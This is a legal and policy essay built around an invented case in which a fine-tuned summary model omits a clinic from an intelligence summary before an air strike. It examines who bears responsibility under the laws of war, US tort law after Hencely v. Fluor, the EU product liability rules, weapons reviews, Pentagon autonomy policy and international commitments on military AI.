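If a military strike breaks the laws of war, the state whose forces carried it out is responsible under international law. Officers who make an honest mistake are rarely convicted of a crime. Companies that supply the software have been hard to sue, although the US Supreme Court removed one of their main protections in April 2026.

In an invented case, an integrator downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old intelligence reports and sells the resulting summary tool to an army. One night the tool receives two reports about a warehouse. An image analyst writes that the vans outside may belong to a militia moving weapons, and an informant says a charity has run a clinic in the building since spring. The summary calls the building a "militia weapons depot" and leaves out the clinic. A colonel who expects the vans to leave in twenty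 minutes reads the summary and approves an air strike, which kills fourteen patients and nurses.

### The state

Under the law of state responsibility, anything a state's armed forces do counts as the state's conduct, even if soldiers exceed their orders. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires a state that breaks the laws of war to pay compensation where the case demands it, and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, repeats the rule. The army's government can't pass this responsibility to the integrator, because one of the army's own officers approved the strike.

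The deaths alone don't prove a breach. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The army probably breached that duty if the colonel could have opened both reports in a minute, but it might not have if the informant's report arrived an hour after the strike. An army that knew its tool sometimes dropped important details but let officers rely on it would find it harder to argue that it had done everything feasible.

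In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence staff had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Three Chinese journalists died. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for damage to the embassy. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The committee would probably have reached the same conclusions if a model had misidentified the building.

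China was able to press for compensation, but the families of the people killed in the clinic would have much less influence. They generally couldn't take the state to an international court themselves. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from events in a foreign country. The Pentagon can offer the families payments without admitting liability, but it doesn't have to.

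### The colonel and the analyst

To convict the colonel of a war crime, prosecutors would usually have to prove that she meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact is a defense if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Some international judgments have accepted recklessness instead, but believing a plausible summary for twenty minutes would be a weak example of it. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court.

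Commanders can also be liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule would apply if an analyst had deliberately deleted the clinic from the summary. It doesn't apply to a software error, because a model can't commit a crime.

Military discipline requires less proof. An American officer can be punished for dereliction of duty through neglect, even without intending harm. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members over the attack. Its investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but that nobody had intended to hit a hospital, so it brought no criminal charges.

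The colonel's position would therefore depend largely on her orders. If a standing order told officers to read the source reports before approving any strike, and the system's records showed she hadn't opened them, a charge of neglect would be fairly easy to prove. If her headquarters expected her to approve a target every four minutes, the generals who set that pace would deserve more of the blame. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

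A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That is correct as law, but it could encourage an army to blame the last person to use the system, who could easily be the analyst who forwarded the summary. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

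President Trump's June 2026 memorandum also makes commanders accountable for how their forces use AI, but that passage concerns Americans' civil liberties and privacy, not foreign civilians near a target. The White House text defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting, analysing and fixing failures, but the term appears in none of its orders. If there is a duty to investigate the clinic strike as an AI failure, it may be in the memorandum's classified annex.

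### The integrator and the developer

The army could claim compensation from the integrator if the tool did not meet the terms of their contract, but the families would receive none of it. The government can also agree in advance to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, in which case taxpayers would bear much of the cost.

The model's developer is even further removed from the strike. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which cover many open-weight models, disclaim warranties and most liability. The victims' families never agreed to those terms, so the disclaimers may not bind them. They would still have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, even though another company had retrained the model for a task the developer may never have known about. The case against the developer would be much stronger if it had been paid to fine-tune the model for targeting.

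American contractors have two main arguments against negligence claims, both based on the government's immunity. One, the government contractor defence, comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, as the military had specified. It protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

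The other argument relies on the combatant activities exception, the part of the Federal Tort Claims Act that protects the government from claims over wartime combat. Some lower courts had extended this protection to contractors working under military command, even when the contractors disobeyed military instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that extension by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026.

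In 2016, a Taliban operative working for Fluor's subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and badly injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the combatant activities exception does not itself apply to contractors, and that Hencely could sue Fluor because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling replaces a blanket rule with an inquiry into the contractor's specific conduct.

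### Would the families now win in an American court?

If the army in the invented case were American, the integrator could still raise the *Boyle* defence, but it might not apply. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the defence generally doesn't cover stock products or defects that the government's specifications didn't address. It repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can still add a safety feature that state law requires, so it can be liable for leaving the feature out.

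The summary tool looks more like the air conditioner than the helicopter. Officials could specify one-page summaries in a certain format, but not the model's billions of weights. If the integrator chose the training data and trained the model to sound too certain, it would struggle to argue that the government had designed that flaw. The integrator would have a better defence if it had warned officials that leaving out unconfirmed reports could hide a protected site, and they had insisted on leaving them out anyway.

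The integrator might argue that the Pentagon approved the design by testing and accepting the finished model. This argument would be stronger if officials had studied the model's faults in detail than if they had rushed its approval in 30 days. Faster approval could therefore expose contractors to more liability, although no court has yet ruled on such a case.

The families would face obstacles that Hencely did not. He sued over a contractor's failure to supervise a worker, whereas a colonel made the decision that killed the families' relatives. The majority left room to block a suit where the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". That description clearly fits the strike, but less clearly fits the integrator's training of the model. A court would also have to decide whether American or foreign law applied, and whether software counted as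 a product.

The integrator would argue that the colonel should have read the reports. Dissenting in *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito warned of this kind of trial, in which a contractor blames the military, demands sensitive documents and cross-examines commanders about wartime decisions. His concern would be even more serious in a case built on secret intelligence. The government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the reports and the model's records, leaving the families able to sue but with little evidence.

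### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and AI. A person harmed by a product must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market can count as its manufacturer, so an integrator that retrained a model could be liable for it.

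Unlike the EU AI Act, the directive has no general exclusion for military products, so it could apply to a summary tool that a French company sold to the French army. A soldier injured at a base in France because the tool gave a false all-clear might have a reasonable claim against the company.

The families of the people killed in the clinic would find it harder to bring a claim. A European court would first have to decide whether the claim fell under a member state's law or the law of the country where the deaths occurred, and then how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a tool that helps plan attacks. A summary tool that leaves out a clinic is arguably defective, even though a missile isn't defective merely because it kills people. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, lets them presume a defect, but national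 secrecy laws could still keep the army's records out of court.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who published a small model would not be liable, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers would have a weaker claim to the exemption. In either case, an integrator that builds the model into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

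### Does a planning tool need a weapons review?

A weapons review might catch a fault in an adapted model before it causes harm. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China and nearly all European states are bound by the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy since 1974. Governments seldom publish their reviews, and many are not known to have a formal procedure.

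A lawyer reviewing a new artillery shell asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular target. These questions would not reveal that a summary tool omits reports of clinics. A useful question about the tool is whether an officer who relied on it in realistic conditions could still distinguish civilian sites from military ones.

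It is unclear whether the tool needs a review. On a narrow reading, a weapon is something that injures people or damages property, which a summary can't do by itself. On a broader reading, "means or method of warfare" includes how an army chooses what to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, with new definitions and regulations.

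Taken literally, that proposal could require legal review of maps, radios and spreadsheets. A more workable test is whether officers use the output to decide what to strike. A tool that summarises road conditions for a supply convoy wouldn't need a weapons review, while one that labels buildings as weapons depots would. The same software could do both, so the army would have to review it if a headquarters moved it from logistics to targeting.

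Retraining creates a similar problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advises states to review an existing weapon again if they modify it in a way that changes its function. Fine-tuning a general model to identify targets would clearly call for a new review. Even a monthly update on new place names might, because any retraining can change how the model handles uncertain reports. A full legal review of every update would be slow. An army could instead rerun a fixed set of difficult cases, including hidden hospitals and schools, and ask for a legal review if the results got worse or the tool's purpose changed.

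The colonel would still have to verify the target, because commanders must take precautions in attack whether or not their software legally counts as a weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons would not have required senior officials to approve the summary tool either. The January 2023 version of *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In the clinic case the colonel selected the target, so the aircraft and its missile do not meet that definition.

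If the tool sent the warehouse's coordinates straight to an armed drone that attacked without human approval, senior officials would then have to review the system before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applied. One exemption covers certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle alone. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, mission or targets differ substantially from those already approved.

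Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment, which a commander might exercise hours before a weapon chooses its target. It doesn't require a human operator "in the loop", although the official who spoke to NOTUS claimed there had always been one under the directive. In July 2026 Just Security published an argument that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that the pending update should tighten the definitions.

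By early December, three months after the update was due, there was no public confirmation that the Pentagon had issued it, so the January 2023 text was still the latest public version. Trump's memorandum also requires yearly reviews after the update. Senator Gallego (2026) had asked Hegseth in a letter on 12 June how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

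Congress may impose its own limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but Congress had not finished the bill by early December. Even a strict requirement for human responsibility might not have prevented the strike on the clinic, because a human was responsible for it.

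### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. They argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could control or foresee. Nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it may cause a death for which neither its maker nor its user deserves blame. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it can't understand or suffer punishment.

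The argument is most persuasive for a weapon that picks its own targets. In the clinic case, several people could have decided differently. The integrator chose the training data, army testers chose the test reports, a general set the pace of work, and the colonel approved the strike. None of them needed to foresee this particular error to know that language models sometimes leave out important facts. On this view, existing law is enough if someone assigns each of these duties to a named person and keeps records that show who failed.

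But everyone might have acted reasonably. The testers might have tried 300 reports and found no serious omissions, and the colonel might have followed a sensible procedure that allowed her to rely on summaries when time was short. Small, excusable errors by several people don't make any one of them criminally guilty. The Belgrade case shows that this problem existed long before language models. Language models make it worse because investigators can interview an analyst who misread a map, but can't reliably find out why a model dropped a sentence.

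Records would still help a great deal. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state, not the supplier, should run the software layer around a military model. That layer would log which model and version produced an output, the prompt, the rules that applied, any human intervention and the outcome. Officers could reject the output, ambiguous cases would go to a more senior officer, and no output could trigger an attack by itself. The proposal is only a design, and no trial has shown that it works under pressure. But in the clinic case, such a log would show within hours whether the informant's report had reached the model and whether the colonel had opened it.

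A log can also protect the institution. If the software requires the colonel to tick a box confirming that she has checked the sources, she may tick it without reading them, and the record will then make her look solely to blame. An army could reduce this risk by also recording how long officers had for each decision, how many they made that night and who set those limits.

Assigning duties on paper isn't enough either. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for target recognition, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The claim that existing law suffices therefore depends on the army's willingness to enforce its own rules. That claim is stronger on discipline than on compensation, since even a perfect record of who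 failed would not give the families a court that could hear them. A fund that paid for wrongful civilian deaths without requiring proof of fault would help them more than a new criminal offence would.

### What states have promised each other

Mishra and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that no global agreement regulated military AI, and that was still true a year later. Governments have instead made political promises that are not legally binding.

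| Commitment | Covers models that support decisions? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Joined | Joined |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | Led it | Did not join |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | Joined | Did not join |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Yes | Voted for | Voted for |
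| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Yes | Did not join | Did not join |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | No, though it mentions wider concerns about military AI | Voted for | Abstained |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Not directly | Accepted | Accepted |

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Support from the major powers has shrunk as the promises have become more specific. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 summit's modest call to action. In 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

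The political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 fits the clinic case best, because it covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it promise to test systems throughout their working lives, use methods that their own personnel can audit, and train operators not to trust a system's output too readily. An army that did all this might well have noticed that the tool left out unwelcome reports. But the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties, and the Trump administration's preference for fewer restrictions makes it hard to know how seriously the United States still takes it.

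In a December 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and asked states for their views. The Assembly has also adopted narrower resolutions on autonomous weapons. The United States supported the one in 2023 but voted against another in 2025.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument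 on autonomous weapons*). According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The convention works by consensus, so any member could block a stronger mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, says an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Because the conference decided by consensus, the United States and China both accepted the decision, which has not happened at a REAIM summit since 2023.

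Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what the talks would mean for civilians and for the challenges of algorithmic warfare. They will probably mean very little for the people in the clinic, because a colonel approved this strike and the experts' earlier drafts describe weapons that identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening. The new text could cover more cases if it also required whoever approves an attack to have the time and information to question a machine's suggestion. A state that wanted to keep its planning tools out of the agreement could block that wording too.
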